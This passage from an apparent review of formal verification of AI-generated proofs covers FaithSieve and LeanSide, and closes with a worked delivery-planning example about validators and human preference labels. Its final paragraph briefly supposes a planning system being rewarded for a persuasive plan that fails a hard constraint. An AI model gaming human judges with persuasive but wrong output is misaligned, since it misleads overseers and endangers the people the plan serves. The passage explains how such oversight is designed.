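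In one proof, a model derived the equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 and concluded that a is 4/3. Lean proved that a can't be 4/3 under the proof's assumptions. In explaining the example, Wang and colleagues wrongly give the correct value as 4/5. Adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a is 8/5. Lean didn't check their explanation, and the error doesn't affect their theorem, which states only that a isn't 4/3.

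On 350 olympiad proofs, GPT-5.4 alone identified the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, 72.29% of the time. With FaithSieve, it did so 81.43% of the time. Much of the improvement came from rejecting fewer correct proofs, 14 out of 153 instead of 33. It accepted 8 of the 197 faulty proofs with or without FaithSieve.

The fidelity check was essential. When the researchers loosened or removed it, accuracy fell to 70.86%, slightly below that of GPT-5.4 alone, so formal evidence about the wrong statement was no better than none. Yet the check is unreliable. Two experts reviewed 135 translated statements and found 20 unfaithful, and the system had accepted 13 of those. It had also accepted 105 of the 115 faithful ones. Most of the accepted translations were therefore faithful, mainly because most were faithful before the check.

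FaithSieve used about 137 times as much text per problem as asking GPT-5.4 directly. To test whether the extra computation alone explained the gain, the researchers had a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, judge another set of 200 solutions repeatedly, using a similar amount of computation. A vote among 241 judgements was right 51.0% of the time, no better than a single judgement, while FaithSieve was right 61.0% of the time. On 90 of the 200 problems, the model gave the same verdict all 241 times, as would be expected from a bias.

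Wang and colleagues describe their system as an aid to auditing, not a replacement for human mathematical judgement. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) show what happens when the person who wrote the proof can check the translation. Their system lets students write proofs in ordinary language, translates each step into Lean, and shows the student an English version of what Lean checked. The researchers used it in a university linear algebra course and observed 23 participants, who submitted 137 proofs.

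The system rarely accepted a faulty proof, but it failed to accept 15 of the 56 fully correct ones, marking 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete. A low error rate on individual steps can have this effect. The system rejected about 4% of the correct steps that it had translated faithfully. If such mistakes were independent, a correct proof of eight steps would have a 28% chance of having at least one step wrongly rejected (1 − 0.96⁸).

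Many of these rejections came from the way the system searched for proofs. To respond quickly, it relied on a library of small results that the researchers had prepared for the expected solutions, so it could fail on a valid step from an unusual approach. Students also left out details that any reader would assume. If a student wrote P = UΣV without stating that these were matrices, the system might treat them as ordinary numbers. As with the Lean labels for LeanPRM, a rejection was weaker evidence about the mathematics than an acceptance.

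Translation also introduced errors, more often when the student's step was wrong. Experts judged 22 of 117 incorrect steps unfaithfully translated, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. When a student forgot to transpose a matrix, for example, the product could be impossible to state in Lean. The system would then repair the mistake to make the statement compile, and could mark the student's wrong step as verified.

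Students were fairly good at judging whether a translation was faithful, matching the experts on 87% of the faithful translations and 83% of the unfaithful ones. In 11 rounds of revision, a student found a mistake because the system's corrected version differed from what they had written. In the three cases where students overlooked an unfaithful translation, usually the step had a green mark beside it and they were focusing on the steps with error messages. Students also recognised nearly all of the system's mistaken objections, often because they could check a single step themselves even when they weren't sure of the whole proof.

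The students in LeanSide had an advantage over most annotators because they knew what they had meant. A reviewer checking a translation of somebody else's proof has to work that out from the text.

### Dividing the work on a delivery plan

A small planning task shows how human judges and checkers can divide the work. Suppose a van leaves a depot at 9:00 with a vaccine for a clinic, books for a school and a wheelchair for someone at home. The drive from the depot takes 20 minutes to the house and 30 to either the school or the clinic. The drive between the house and the school takes 15 minutes, between the school and the clinic 25, and between the house and the clinic 35. Each stop lasts 5 minutes. The dispatcher requires every parcel to reach its address, the vaccine to arrive by 10:00 and the van to be back by 11:15.

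An AI system proposes three plans, and a validator checks them:

| Order of stops | House | School | Clinic | Back at depot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, school, clinic | 9:20 | 9:40 | 10:10 | 10:45 | Rejected, vaccine late |
| House, clinic, school | 9:20 | 10:30 | 10:00 | 11:05 | Accepted |
| Clinic, school, house | 10:20 | 10:00 | 9:30 | 10:45 | Accepted |

Nobody needs to vote on the first plan, because it would deliver the vaccine ten minutes late. An annotator might still like it for its short route and the early arrival of the wheelchair.

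People still have to check the requirements that the validator used, and different people know different parts. The driver can say whether 35 minutes from the house to the clinic is realistic on a weekday morning. The dispatcher can confirm that the list of parcels is complete. The clinic's pharmacist knows where the vaccine's deadline comes from, and she may find an example easier to judge than a formula. If she sees the second plan, she might point out that the vaccine can spend only an hour outside a refrigerator and that staff take it out at 8:45 to load the van, so the deadline should be 9:45. Once the dispatcher corrects the deadline, the validator rejects the second plan too.

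People still have to make the decisions that don't follow from the travel times. The corrected deadline leaves only one of the three plans, and under it the wheelchair arrives an hour later than it could have. The dispatcher may decide that this delay is too long and send a second van, or ask the customer whether a neighbour could accept the wheelchair. The driver can judge whether the written instructions are clear.

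Some judgements can later become formal requirements. If the pharmacist decides that the vaccine should arrive at least ten minutes before its limit, the dispatcher can add that rule, and the validator will apply it to every future plan. The third plan would still meet this rule by five minutes.

If a developer also wants to train the planning system on people's preferences, the validator should remove the failed plans before annotators compare the rest. The system can then learn from their labels which acceptable plan people prefer, without being rewarded for a persuasive plan that spoils the vaccine.
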